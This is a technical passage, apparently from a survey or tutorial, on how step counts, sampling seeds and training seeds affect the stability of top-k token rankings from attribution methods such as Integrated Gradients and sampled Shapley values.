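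*XU-RS* shows that a few reference inputs can need many more steps than the rest. It compares a prompt with 128 reference inputs, using 512 steps for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. This takes 73,216 gradient evaluations, 28% of the number needed to use 2,048 steps for every reference. The actual saving is smaller because this count excludes the earlier calculations and checks.

Very small numbers of steps can also change the conclusion of a study. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses seven steps to attribute a language model's behaviour to its internal components, and its main result is a difference in how similar two sets of attributions are. Repeating the analysis with fewer steps gave these differences:

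| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Somebody who compared only two steps with three would have concluded that the result had settled at 0.10, less than half its later size.

### When more steps stop mattering

Several experiments suggest that IG needs fewer steps for a useful ranking than for an accurate total. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, applied IG to a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. Going from 10 to 300 steps cut the completeness error from 8.1% to 0.7%. Replacing the top 20% of words with padding lowered the log-probability of the predicted class by 0.984 when IG used 10 steps and by 0.940 when it used 300, so the extra steps didn't help find words that mattered more. Sanyal and Ren conclude that once the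 error is low enough, reducing it further hardly affects the explanations.

Enguehard found much the same for BERT on SST-2. Raising IG from 50 to 250 steps cut the completeness error from 0.304 to 0.055, but comprehensiveness rose only from 0.345 to 0.352. His own Sequential IG reached 0.373 with 10 steps per word. It computes a separate path for each word, and the sentences averaged about 25 words, so this took about as much computation as IG with 250 steps. With 50 steps per word, Sequential IG reached 0.392.

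Sequential IG's completeness error was nearly 5 in these runs, but this doesn't indicate bad integration, because the method's scores aren't meant to add up to the total that completeness requires. The integration should instead be checked by comparing each word's score before normalization with its leave-one-out score, which it should equal.

As with the comparisons of baselines, similar averages don't prove that the lists were the same. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) used IG scores from a RoBERTa news classifier to detect texts in which an attacker had replaced words. A measure of how close the replaced words came to the top of the ranking barely changed after 25 steps, from 0.644 to 0.645. Yet the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.803 at 10 steps to 0.839 at 100, with the largest gains between 25 and 50. The IG scores were evidently still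 changing in some way after the ranking measure had levelled off.

Image models seem to need fewer steps. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) compared 20, 50, 100 and 200 steps with 300 for three image classifiers. Even with 20 steps, the average Spearman correlation with the 300-step ranking was above 0.998 for every classifier. For one classifier, the calculation took about two and a half minutes with 20 steps, instead of 16 with 300.

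But these rankings are very different from a top-k list of tokens. De Santis and colleagues ranked 200 images by how much a concept such as "striped" contributed to the prediction. Each contribution combined IG scores from many positions inside the network, and errors in the individual scores can cancel when they are added. A token's score is also a sum, over the token's coordinates. But a top-k list compares tokens within one text, and two of them may be nearly tied.

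*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) measures top-k overlap, although it ranks paths through an image network instead of parts of the input. On 1,012 images of the digit 3, the completeness error was below 1% of the output difference even at 8 steps, the smallest setting. The overlap with the list from 512 steps increased with the number of steps and was above 0.9 for the vast majority of images at 64 steps. So 64 steps were enough on this task, but the low error at 8 steps did not show that the list had stabilized. No comparable measurement of token lists has turned up for large language models.

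### Paths that stay close to real words

More steps place more points on the straight line from the baseline to the input, but most of those points aren't near the embedding of any word. The gradients there come from inputs unlike anything in training, and computing them more precisely doesn't make them more relevant. Sanyal and Ren's Discretized IG therefore follows a different path for each word:

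1. Start at the word's embedding and look through its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary for a suitable anchor word.
2. Adjust the anchor's coordinates where necessary, so that every coordinate lies between its value for the word and its value for the baseline. The result is the next point on the path.
3. Repeat from the anchor until the path has the chosen number of points, and then connect it to the baseline.

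The points are no longer evenly spaced, so the sum multiplies each gradient by the actual distance to the next point:

$$\mathrm{DIG}_i(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\,\bigl(x_i^{k+1} - x_i^k\bigr)$$

Here $x^k$ is the $k$-th point and $i$ indexes the coordinates. The exact integral along any such path satisfies completeness, but how it divides the total among the tokens depends on the path. Discretized IG and ordinary IG can therefore give different lists even with unlimited steps.

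For Discretized IG, adding points also changes the path itself. Sanyal and Ren report these completeness errors for DistilBERT on SST-2:

| Points | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG | 8.1% | 3.4% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Discretized IG | 2.3% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 11.0% |

Adding points to Discretized IG increases its error because the extra points lengthen the path instead of filling it in. To reduce the error, Sanyal and Ren keep the path and insert the midpoint between every two neighbouring points. Three rounds of this lowered the error from 4.9% to 1.9%. The result on the log-probability test got slightly worse, with the drop shrinking from 1.259 to 1.181, perhaps because the midpoints lie further from real words.

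Sinha Roy and Kundu try to keep the path near the straight line by placing evenly spaced points on the line and then picking an anchor word near each one. On BERT and DistilBERT, their method's median completeness error was 15% to 31%, depending on the task, compared with 30% to 110% for Discretized IG. Both ranges are far above the usual 5% limit. For Discretized IG on DistilBERT and SST-2, Sinha Roy and Kundu report a median of 33%, but Sanyal and Ren report an average below 5%. A few extreme texts can't explain this difference, since they would raise an average more than a median. Sinha Roy and Kundu don't discuss the difference.

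Sanyal and Ren require each coordinate to move in only one direction along the path, and say the Riemann sum needs this. Enguehard is right to disagree, because a more general form of the integral allows a path to turn back and completeness still holds. Dropping the requirement would let the path go through unadjusted word embeddings.

### Doubling until the list settles

Makino and colleagues recommend choosing the number of steps separately for each text, by starting with a power of two and doubling until the error settles. For a top-k list, the list has to settle as well:

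1. Compute the scores with a moderate number of steps, such as 50, and record the top-k list and the completeness error.
2. Double the number of steps and do the same again.
3. Stop when the error is below 5% and the list has stayed the same through two doublings.

If the output difference is close to zero, the percentage error is useless, and comparing the absolute error with the k-th score is better.

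When the number of steps doubles from $m$ to $2m$, the program can keep the gradients it has computed at the points $j/m$, which are also on the new grid, and compute only the ones in between. Going from 50 to 800 steps by doubling therefore takes 800 gradient evaluations in total, instead of the 1,550 needed to start afresh each time.

Applied to tokens A and B from five steps upwards, the procedure gives:

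| Steps | B's score | Completeness error | First token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 63% | A |
| 10 | 0 | 63% | A |
| 20 | 1.25 | 94% | B |
| 40 | 0.63 | 16% | B |
| 80 | 0.31 | 23% | B |
| 160 | 0.47 | 4% | B |
| 320 | 0.55 | 6% | B |

The scores at 5 and 10 steps are identical, so an analyst who checked only whether the list had changed might stop there with the wrong token ranked first. Checking the completeness error, which is 63%, prevents this. The procedure stops at 160 steps, with the tokens in the right order and B's score within 0.03 of its true value. Doubling the number of steps again would raise the error back above 5%, as happened with some of Makino and colleagues' texts, but it wouldn't change the list.

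When the error halves each time the number of steps doubles, the error remaining in a score is about as large as the score's last change. The list should therefore be safe if every token's score moved by less than half the gap at the cut. At 80 steps, B still leads A by only 0.01, and its score has just moved by 0.31, so the order isn't yet reliable. At 320 steps, B leads by 0.25 and its score has moved by 0.08, less than half the gap. This estimate assumes a smooth gradient, so it can still be wrong if a spike falls between all the sample points.

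*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining models of the Earth system, compares the scores and rankings at $m$ and $2m$ steps and tracks the completeness error alongside them. Because the error still varied considerably at four steps, it recommends eight when a suitable graphics processor is available. It compares the two sets of scores using a correlation over all inputs, but overlap at k is the better measure for a top-k list.

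Some lists won't stabilize within any reasonable number of steps because the k-th and (k+1)-th tokens have nearly equal scores. A reader would learn nothing useful about the model from thousands more steps that separate 0.100 from 0.099. It makes more sense to print both tokens and mark them as tied.

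## The explainer's random seed

LIME, sampled Shapley values, Expected Gradients and SmoothGrad draw random samples, so changing the explainer seed can change their top-k lists even when the model, text and target stay the same. IG with a fixed baseline and number of steps draws no random samples.

An analyst who always uses the same seed will always get the same list, but this hides the sampling error without reducing it. If seed 1 puts "plot" in fifth place and seed 2 puts "I" there, running seed 1 again doesn't show which is right. Drawing more samples helps because the estimated scores approach their exact values.

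If the target depends on an answer sampled from a language model, that answer also varies from run to run, and the explainer's seed doesn't control this variation.

### Where the sampling error comes from

A token's effect on the target usually depends on which other tokens are present. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, give a small example. They had BART-Large-MNLI, an older and fairly small model, sort the sentence "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace" into one of six industry sectors. They then removed "AI", "lending" or both and recorded the probability of "finance":

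| Words present | Neither | AI | lending | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of "finance" | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.33 |

Adding "lending" first raises the probability by 0.66, and adding it when "AI" is already present raises it by 0.30. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.48. Two words need only four model runs, so Chen and Guo could calculate the value exactly, without a seed. They also treat phrases such as "for this quarter" as single units, which keeps the number of runs small.

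For longer texts, programs estimate the average from a sample of orders:

1. Put the tokens in a random order.
2. Start from the empty or baseline text, add the tokens one at a time in that order, and record how much the target changes each time.
3. Repeat this for M random orders and average the changes for each token.

With a single order, the estimate for "lending" is either 0.66 or 0.30, never their average of 0.48. Its standard deviation is 0.18 with one order and 0.018 with 100.

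Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, use this procedure to rank the sentences of retrieved documents, and they prove a limit on the error. If the target lies between 0 and B and there are n units to score, then with probability at least 1 − δ every estimate is within

$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{M}}$$

of its exact value. (They add a further term because a small trained network supplies their target values.) They chose M = 50 for contexts of about ten sentences. For δ = 0.05, the formula then gives 0.49B, so the theorem guarantees each score only to within about half of the target's whole range. The actual errors are probably much smaller, since the bound has to hold for the worst possible target, but it's too loose to tell an analyst whether a top-k list is right. Chen and colleagues themselves recommend more than 50 samples.

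### The chance that two tokens swap places

A more useful estimate looks at one pair of tokens at a time. Suppose the first token's exact score is higher than the second's by Δ. Each sample gives a difference between the two tokens' contributions, and these differences have mean Δ and standard deviation σ. The average of M independent differences also has mean Δ, but its standard deviation is σ/√M. By the central limit theorem, it approximately follows a normal distribution if M is large enough. The explainer puts the tokens in the wrong order when this average is below zero, which happens with probability

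$$P(\text{swap}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{M}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

In the film example, the gap at the cut for k = 5 is 0.02, between "plot" and "I". Suppose this is the gap between the exact scores that a sampled explainer is trying to estimate, and that σ = 0.2:

| Samples | 25 | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
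| Chance of the wrong order | 31% | 16% | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| Chance that two runs disagree | 43% | 27% | 4.4% | 0.006% |

Each entry in the second row is 2p(1 − p), where p is the entry above it, because two runs with independent seeds disagree when exactly one of them is wrong.

For k = 3, the gap at the cut is 0.25. With the same σ, even 25 samples would almost never put "it" on the list in place of "but". The number of samples needed to keep the chance of a swap at Φ(−z) is

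$$M \approx \left(\frac{z\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

so halving the gap quadruples the work. If the gap were 0.001, keeping the chance of a swap at 2.3% would take 160,000 samples. The accuracy of scores far from the cut hardly matters. The estimate for "loved", which scores 2.10, could be wrong by a whole point without affecting which tokens are in the top three.

If two exact scores are equal, Δ is zero and each order has a one-half chance, however many samples the analyst draws. For example, "dreadful" and "awful" have equal scores when either word alone is enough for the label. In each sample, the word that comes first gets all the credit, so the top-1 list depends on which word comes first more often.

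The formula covers only one pair of tokens. A long prompt may have a dozen tokens close to the top-k cutoff, and the chance that at least one crosses it is higher than the chance for any single pair.

The normal approximation also fails when a token matters rarely but strongly. If it changes the target in only 1 of 100 orders, a sample of 50 random orders will miss the effect 61% of the time. When that happens, the token's estimated score and standard deviation are both zero, so the result looks certain.

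### Sampling until the list is settled

Nobody knows Δ and σ in advance, but a program can estimate them as it samples. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa et al., 2023) uses such estimates to stop sampling as soon as the top-k list is reasonably certain. The paper applies this to credit scoring, where American lenders have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. It therefore ranks features by how much they contributed to the rejection, not by absolute value.

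Their guarantee has two parameters, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every listed feature has an exact score no more than ε below the true k-th highest score. The list may therefore include a feature from outside the true top k, but only if it nearly ties with one that belongs there. Without this tolerance, an exact tie could keep the program running forever.

The procedure for sampled Shapley values is:

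1. Draw a minimum number of samples for each feature, and compute its average contribution and a confidence interval. With d features, each interval has a probability of at most δ/d of missing the exact score.
2. Put the k features with the highest averages in one group and the rest in another.
3. In the high group, find the feature whose interval reaches lowest. In the low group, find the one whose interval reaches highest.
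4. Stop if the second interval extends above the bottom of the first by no more than ε. Otherwise, draw another sample for each of these two features, update their intervals, and return to step 2.

Suppose k = 2 in the film example, with signed scores, and the intervals are 1.50 to 2.70 for "loved" and 0.45 to 0.65 for "but". The highest upper end among the other tokens is 0.42, for "it". Since 0.42 is below 0.45, the procedure stops. A simpler rule would continue until every interval was narrower than ε. With ε = 0.05, the interval for "loved" would have to become 24 times narrower, which takes 24² = 576 times as many samples, even though "loved" is already clearly on the list.

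Kariyappa and colleagues compared the two stopping rules on small neural networks trained on four credit datasets, with k = 4, ε = 0.005 and a δ of one in a million. The table gives the average number of model evaluations per explanation:

| Dataset | Features | Sampled Shapley, simple rule | Sampled Shapley, new procedure | KernelSHAP, simple rule | KernelSHAP, new rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
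| German Credit | 61 | 397,607 | 27,982 | 221,114 | 27,632 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11 | 10,501 | 3,184 | 6,883 | 5,593 |
| HELOC | 23 | 95,641 | 9,221 | 59,230 | 12,986 |
| UCI Credit | 15 | 53,460 | 14,485 | 34,336 | 7,275 |

The reduction ranges from a factor of 1.2 to 14.2. KernelSHAP estimates all the scores together from the same samples, so it can use the new stopping rule but can't concentrate its sampling on two features.

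The 27,982 evaluations of the credit model on German Credit took only 0.15 seconds. A language model that processed ten texts a second would need about 47 minutes to run that many to explain one output. A larger ε would shorten this time, and ε = 0.005 may be stricter than most analysts need for a list of tokens.

The guarantee is also weaker than it looks. The intervals account for the number of features, but not for the program checking them again after every new sample, which gives it more chances to stop too early. This may not matter much in practice when δ is one in a million, but it could when δ is 0.05. The guarantee also doesn't cover the order of features within the list, though Kariyappa and colleagues suggest running the procedure for every k from 1 upwards to obtain an ordering.

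### Testing a finished ranking

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) accounts for the repeated checks. It starts with a simpler case, where the analyst already has a set of scores and wants to know how much of the ranking to trust.

To test a top-k set, they compare every feature on the list with every feature off it. If the closest competitor is the hardest to rule out, the test for feature i against feature j comes down to

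$$\frac{\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2/n_i + \sigma_j^2/n_j}} \ge z_{1-\alpha/2}$$

The numerator is the estimated gap, and the denominator is its standard error, computed from the standard deviations and sample counts of the two features. The threshold is 1.96 if the analyst accepts a 5% risk of error (α = 0.05). The set passes only if every comparison passes, so the usual correction for multiple tests is unnecessary. The calculation takes into account that the analyst chose the listed features because they happened to score highest.

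To test the order as well, they check whether the first feature beats all those below it, then do the same for the second, and so on until a test fails. If three features pass, the analyst can report the first three ranks and leave the rest unordered.

Solving the condition for the number of samples per feature gives

$$n' = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)$$

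This is the swap formula rearranged. If the samples for "plot" and "I" are independent, the last bracket is 0.2² = 0.04, and the formula gives 385 samples per token. Even if the gap is exactly 0.02, a new estimate from 385 samples will fall below 0.02, and fail the test, about half the time. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest adding a small buffer, such as 10%, but this raises the chance of passing to only about 54%. For a 90% chance, the analyst needs about 1,050 samples per token.

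They tested the method on small networks for five tabular datasets with 12 to 30 features. For each of 30 inputs per dataset, they computed Shapley values 50 times with each of two sampling methods and took the most common ranking as correct. They counted how often a wrong ranking or top-5 set passed the test. In all 60 combinations of settings, the highest error rate among the 30 inputs was at or below the chosen α.

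However, the tests often confirmed few places in the ranking. For more than a quarter of the German Credit inputs, they couldn't confirm even the first place at α = 0.05. The median number of confirmed places was one, so an analyst with a top-5 ranking could usually be sure of the first feature at most. Raising α to 0.2 increased the median only to two.

Goldwasser and Hooker also offer two ways to keep sampling until the top k pass. The first, SPRT-SHAP, uses a stricter test that remains valid however often the program checks. It confirmed the top-5 set on all five datasets, but the full order of the top five in only one of ten settings. The second, StableSHAP, throws away the samples for any pair that fails and draws new ones, using the formula for n' to decide how many. It draws few samples for features whose rank is clear. In one example, the top feature needed only the initial 100.

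Drawing new samples makes each attempt independent of the last, but each attempt is still another chance of error. Two nearly tied features might pass in the wrong order almost as easily as in the right one. StableSHAP's worst error rates reached but did not exceed the permitted limits of 10% for α = 0.1 and 20% for α = 0.2.

All these methods assume that the estimates are unbiased, independent and approximately normal, with known variances. Goldwasser and Hooker allow users to rank by absolute value, but this biases the estimates for scores near zero. If a token's exact score is 0 and its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1, the absolute value of the estimate averages 0.08. In a long prompt, where the k-th score may be close to zero, such noise can put irrelevant tokens on the list. None of the experiments involved text, so it's unclear how well the error rates would hold for hundreds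 of tokens.

### When the model's answer is random

Language models usually sample each token of an answer from their predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Sampling adds no randomness if the target is the log-probability of a fixed answer, because the model computes it directly. But users of commercial models often see only the text, so they may have to use the similarity between the answers to the full prompt and a shortened one as the target.

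Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, worked out which properties of Shapley values survive this:

| Method | Scores sum to the total | Equal contributions get equal scores | No contribution gets zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley, new answer every time | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley, stored answers | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley within a sliding window | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes |

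With two features, A and B, the Shapley formula adds half the target for A alone to A's score and subtracts half of it from B's, so the two terms cancel when the scores are summed. If the program reruns the model for each score, the target for A alone might be 0.6 in A's score and 0.5 in B's. The sum is then wrong by 0.05, even though the program included every subset.

The other two properties hold only in a narrow sense. Naudot and colleagues prove that a feature gets a score of zero if adding it never changes the measured target. With random answers, the measured target nearly always changes a little, even if the feature has no effect on the model. A useless token will therefore usually get a nonzero score and can end up on the list.

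Storing the answer to each subset of features and reusing it restores all three properties. It also reduces the number of model calls for ten features from 10,240 to 1,024. But it treats one random answer as the model's only answer. If the analyst clears the stored answers and starts again, the new scores will also add up exactly but may produce a different list. Averaging several answers for each subset addresses this instability by bringing the target closer to its expected value, but it doesn't restore the exact sum unless the analyst also stores the averages.

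Naudot and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini to diagnose a patient from a list of up to ten symptoms. The scores from stored answers were more consistently similar to ordinary Shapley values than leave-one-out scores were. But the ordinary Shapley values were themselves computed from random answers, and the comparison used whole sets of scores, so it doesn't show how often a top-k list would change.

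A significance test can show whether a word's effect is larger than the normal variation between answers. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, propose the following:

1. Collect 40 answers to the original prompt.
2. Replace one word with a close synonym and collect 40 answers to the new prompt.
3. Convert every answer to an embedding and measure how far apart the two groups are.
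4. Shuffle the 80 answers into two random groups 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.
5. Repeat this for several synonyms, and average the distances and the p-values.

The distance in step 3 is

$$E = 2A - B - C$$

where A is the average cosine distance between answers from different groups, and B and C are the averages within each group. If every embedding has length one, this simplifies to the squared distance between the two groups' average embeddings. It follows that a word which makes the answers more varied without moving their average gets a score near zero. It also follows that E is never negative, and random variation alone will almost always make it positive. There is therefore always a top-5 list, even if none of the words matters.

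In one example, Rauba and colleagues highlighted the five words with the largest effects in a clinical prompt, and none was significant at the 0.05 level. They conclude that the model is stable, but 40 answers per prompt may be too few to detect a real effect. The 0.05 threshold also doesn't correspond to a 5% error rate, because an average of p-values isn't itself a p-value. The result does show that these five words shouldn't be reported as the reason for the answer.

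Rauba and colleagues also compared word rankings between seven models from 2024 or earlier. The Spearman correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, with 0.14 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They attribute the disagreement to differences between the models. Sampling noise may be partly responsible, since the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied noticeably when they used few answers. Comparing two runs of the same model would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

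### Stable rankings with inaccurate scores

A list can also be stable across samples while the scores behind it are wrong. *XU-RS* found this with Expected Gradients. Its main experiments attribute credal width to the tokens of medical exam questions for two language models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion). Credal width is the difference between the highest and lowest probability that a classifier assigns to an answer, and is meant to express the model's uncertainty due to limited training data.

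To check the numerical accuracy, *XU-RS* computed attributions for four artificial questions on a SmolLM3-based classifier and repeated the calculation with more samples. Besides comparing the rankings, it checked how far the scores were from the total that completeness requires, and how much the full set of attributions changed relative to its size. It set limits of 0.01 for the median completeness error, 0.05 for the largest, and 0.10 for the relative change. The medians were:

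| Reference input | Spearman correlation | Completeness error | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts from the training data | 0.995 | 0.065 | 0.156 |
| The same question without the key test result | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Zero embeddings | 0.984 | 0.643 | 0.338 |

The rankings look almost perfect, but all three completeness errors are above the limit. With zero embeddings, the sum of the scores is off by 0.643, although the width can only lie between 0 and 1.

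One possible explanation is that Expected Gradients uses the same random draws for all the tokens, so their errors can be correlated. If the draws miss half of a region where the width changes quickly, scores that should be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 might come out as 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, which are all too low but still in the right order.

A less harmless explanation involves the L2 norm, which *XU-RS* uses to combine each token's coordinates into one score. Random errors in the coordinates make the norm larger on average, because squaring removes their signs. A token with noisy gradients can therefore rank too high with every seed. The order would then be stable but wrong, and only a large increase in the number of samples would reveal the error.

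For its more accurate calculations, *XU-RS* switched to computing ordinary IG from each reference. With the matched question as the reference, the largest completeness error fell to about 0.00001. In the earlier example with 128 reference inputs, the extra steps for five of them reduced the average error to 0.004 and the largest to 0.025. Ordinary IG removes the error from sampling points on the path, but the result still depends on which reference prompts the analyst drew.

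IG scores can add up almost exactly to a change in the model's output and still describe the wrong comparison. To compare a question containing a test result with the same question without it, *XU-RS* realigned the shorter text and added padding. In one case, including the test result lowered the width by 0.479 when the model was run on both texts as written. With the realigned text as the reference, the width rose by 0.003, and the IG scores correctly added up to that increase. The shifts in the four cases ranged from 0.20 to 0.54. Running the model once on the reference text as written and once on the version used for attribution is enough to detect this problem.

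The highest-ranked tokens in the medical questions did have some effect on the width. In SmolLM3, setting the top token's embedding to zero changed the width by 0.038 more than zeroing a random token's embedding, averaged over 100 questions. In Llama 2, the difference was 0.045, also averaged over 100 questions. These differences are small on a scale from 0 to 1, but their 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. The random tokens came from anywhere in the question or the answer options, so part of the difference may be because they included fewer medical terms and more words like "the" than the top tokens did.

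## The training seed: models that agree on answers but not on tokens

A new explainer seed changes the estimate of a model's scores, whereas a new training seed changes the model itself. Suppose two words always occur together, and let $a$ and $b$ be 1 if a text contains the first or second word and 0 if it doesn't. Here are two models of such texts:

$$F_1 = 0.9a + 0.1b \qquad\qquad F_2 = 0.1a + 0.9b$$

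Because $a = b$ in every text, both models output 1 when the pair is present and 0 when it isn't, so no test on such texts can tell them apart. But with a baseline of 0, IG scores $a$ at 0.9 and $b$ at 0.1 under the first model, and the reverse under the second, so the top token is $a$ for the first and $b$ for the second. Leave-one-out and exact Shapley values give the same scores as IG here because both models are linear.

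The random initial weights can decide which of these models comes out of training. Suppose a program trains $w_a a + w_b b$ by gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error times the weight's input. Since $a$ and $b$ are always equal, both weights change by the same amount at every update, so the difference between them never changes. Training only has to bring their sum to 1. If the initial weights are 0.5 and −0.3, they end at 0.9 and 0.1. If they are −0.3 and 0.5, they end at 0.1 and 0.9. (Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each update, would pull the two weights together and leave the words almost tied.)

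Few real words always occur together, but reviews often express the same verdict several times. If most reviews that contain "dreadful" also contain "awful" or a similar word, a classifier can do well by relying on either word.

### Two heads on one encoder

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) measured how much the list changes with the training seed in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They used four pretrained encoders, all tiny by present standards: BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each. They trained classifiers on four datasets: financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews, and short biographies labelled by profession. Each classifier had an encoder, which turns the tokens into vectors, and a new two-layer classification head, which turns the average of those vectors into a label. For every encoder and dataset, they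 trained two classifiers that differed only in the head's random initial weights.

The two classifiers gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of the test texts, depending on the encoder and dataset. Zafar and colleagues drew 1,000 test texts, left out those with different labels, and computed the Jaccard similarity between the top 25% of tokens for each classifier. They also compared each trained classifier with a copy whose head had random weights. The table gives the averages over the 16 combinations of encoder and dataset:

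| Explainer | Two training seeds | Trained head and random head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| IG | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

Two IG lists with a Jaccard of 56% share about 72% of their tokens, far more than the 25% expected by chance, but a new seed still replaces more than a quarter of the list. Results also varied widely around these averages. IG's Jaccard was 35% for RoBERTa on headlines and 82% for the smaller BERT on whole film reviews. For one sentence about "a deftly wrought suspense yarn", which both classifiers labelled positive, the plain gradient's two lists of six tokens shared only "at" and "yarn". For another positive sentence, the two lists contained the same five tokens.

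The last column looks worse. With the plain gradient, a head that had learned nothing produced lists as close to the trained classifier's as a second trained head did. But Zafar and colleagues randomized only the head, so this "untrained" classifier kept the trained classifier's encoder. By the chain rule, the gradient at token $t$ is

$$g_t = J_t^{\top} h$$

where $J_t$ describes how the encoder's output responds to changes in the token's embedding, and $h$ describes how the target responds to changes in the encoder's output. A random head changes $h$ but not $J_t$. If the encoder responds strongly to a token in most directions, the gradient there will be large for almost any head.

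Using the L2 norm for the three gradient methods adds to this effect because the norm ignores signs. For IG, the norm also depends on the distance between a token's embedding and the baseline, which is the same for both classifiers. KernelSHAP instead gives each token one signed number. A random head may treat "dreadful" as evidence for a label when the trained head treats it as evidence against that label. This would move the word from one end of a signed ranking to the other, which may partly explain why KernelSHAP's agreement fell to 29%.

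The shared encoder affects the two-seed column too. Zafar and colleagues fine-tuned at most the last two layers of the encoder, so their two classifiers shared most of their weights. Classifiers with fewer shared weights would probably agree less.

They also counted it as a failure that the explainers beat random lists even on a classifier with a random head. With BERT on single film-review sentences, they had to replace 43% of the tokens in IG's order before this classifier changed its label, compared with 26% in KernelSHAP's order and 49% in random order. But a random head still computes its label from the tokens, and a good explainer should find the ones it uses. The result shows that a list can beat a random one on this measure even if the model hasn't learned the task.

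### Separate pretraining

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, compared models that did not share a pretrained encoder. They took ten versions of BERT that other researchers had pretrained from different random weights, fine-tuned each on single film-review sentences, and compared the top 25% of tokens for every pair of models. The lists from gradient methods again varied between seeds. They show the results only as plots, so it's hard to say whether separate pretraining made the lists less alike than the 56% to 68% above.

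Their own method, ALTI, varied less. It estimates how much each token's vector contributes to every other at each layer, without using gradients, and multiplies these contributions across layers to get a score for each input token. ALTI leaves out the classification head, so its scores don't show which label a token supports. This may also make it more stable, since the head is one of the parts that differ between seeds.

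Stability alone doesn't make a method good, because a method that always listed the first five tokens of a text would be perfectly stable. But ALTI's tokens did matter to the model. On BERT and the same kind of sentences, ALTI's comprehensiveness was 0.317, compared with 0.223 for IG with the L2 norm.

### Sentences instead of tokens

Ranking whole sentences can remove some of the disagreement. If $a$ and $b$ are in the same sentence, that sentence scores 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 under the first model and 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 under the second. If they are in different sentences, the two models still disagree about which sentence ranks first.

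Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, repeated the two-seed comparison with KernelSHAP on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, using the same four encoders. The top 25% of sentences agreed better than the top 25% of tokens in all 8 combinations of encoder and dataset that used film reviews or medical abstracts. In the 4 combinations with Wikipedia articles, the tokens agreed better, by a median of 4 to 25 percentage points. These articles average 117 sentences, many of which probably repeat the same evidence, so the redundancy is between sentences as well as within them.

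Short texts also make it easy for sentence lists to match exactly. A film review in this dataset has about ten sentences, so the top 25% is two or three. With BERT, the top sentences were identical across the two seeds for 53% of the reviews, while the top tokens were never identical.

For IG too, sentence lists were more stable between seeds than token lists in most combinations. But in 10 of the 12 combinations, IG's sentence lists were also closer to those from a random head than its token lists were, so some of the added stability doesn't come from what the head learned.

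*More Than Words* also raises a doubt about KernelSHAP's 65% in the table above. In its repeated runs on a single BERT film-review classifier, sentence lists had a higher Jaccard than token lists, by a median of 62 points. Since Jaccard can't exceed 100%, the token lists from two runs must have had a typical Jaccard of 38% or less for at least half the reviews. Yet the earlier experiment found a Jaccard of 68% between two *different* BERT classifiers on the same reviews. The most likely explanation is that the earlier experiment used the same random samples for both classifiers, so their sampling errors matched. With independent samples, the 65% would probably have been lower.

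### Equal labels don't make equal functions

Zafar and colleagues present the two-seed comparison as a test of implementation invariance, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as a requirement for attribution methods. Under this requirement, two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs should get the same attributions, even if they differ internally. IG meets it because it uses only the function's gradients, and equal functions have equal gradients everywhere.

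The seed experiments can't show that IG violates implementation invariance, which applies only to models whose outputs match on all inputs. The classifiers agreed on the labels of most test texts, but a label only shows which logit is highest. Two classifiers can both label a review negative even if one gives that label a probability of 99% and the other 51%.

Equal outputs on every real text wouldn't guarantee equal attribution scores, as $F_1$ and $F_2$ show. The two models agree at every point of IG's path. Halfway along, for example, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5 and both models output 0.5. Their scores differ because the gradient for $a$ measures the effect of changing $a$ while $b$ stays fixed, which never happens in the texts. On a text with $a$ alone, the first model would output 0.9 and the second 0.1, so an explainer that gave both models the same top token would be wrong about one of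 them.

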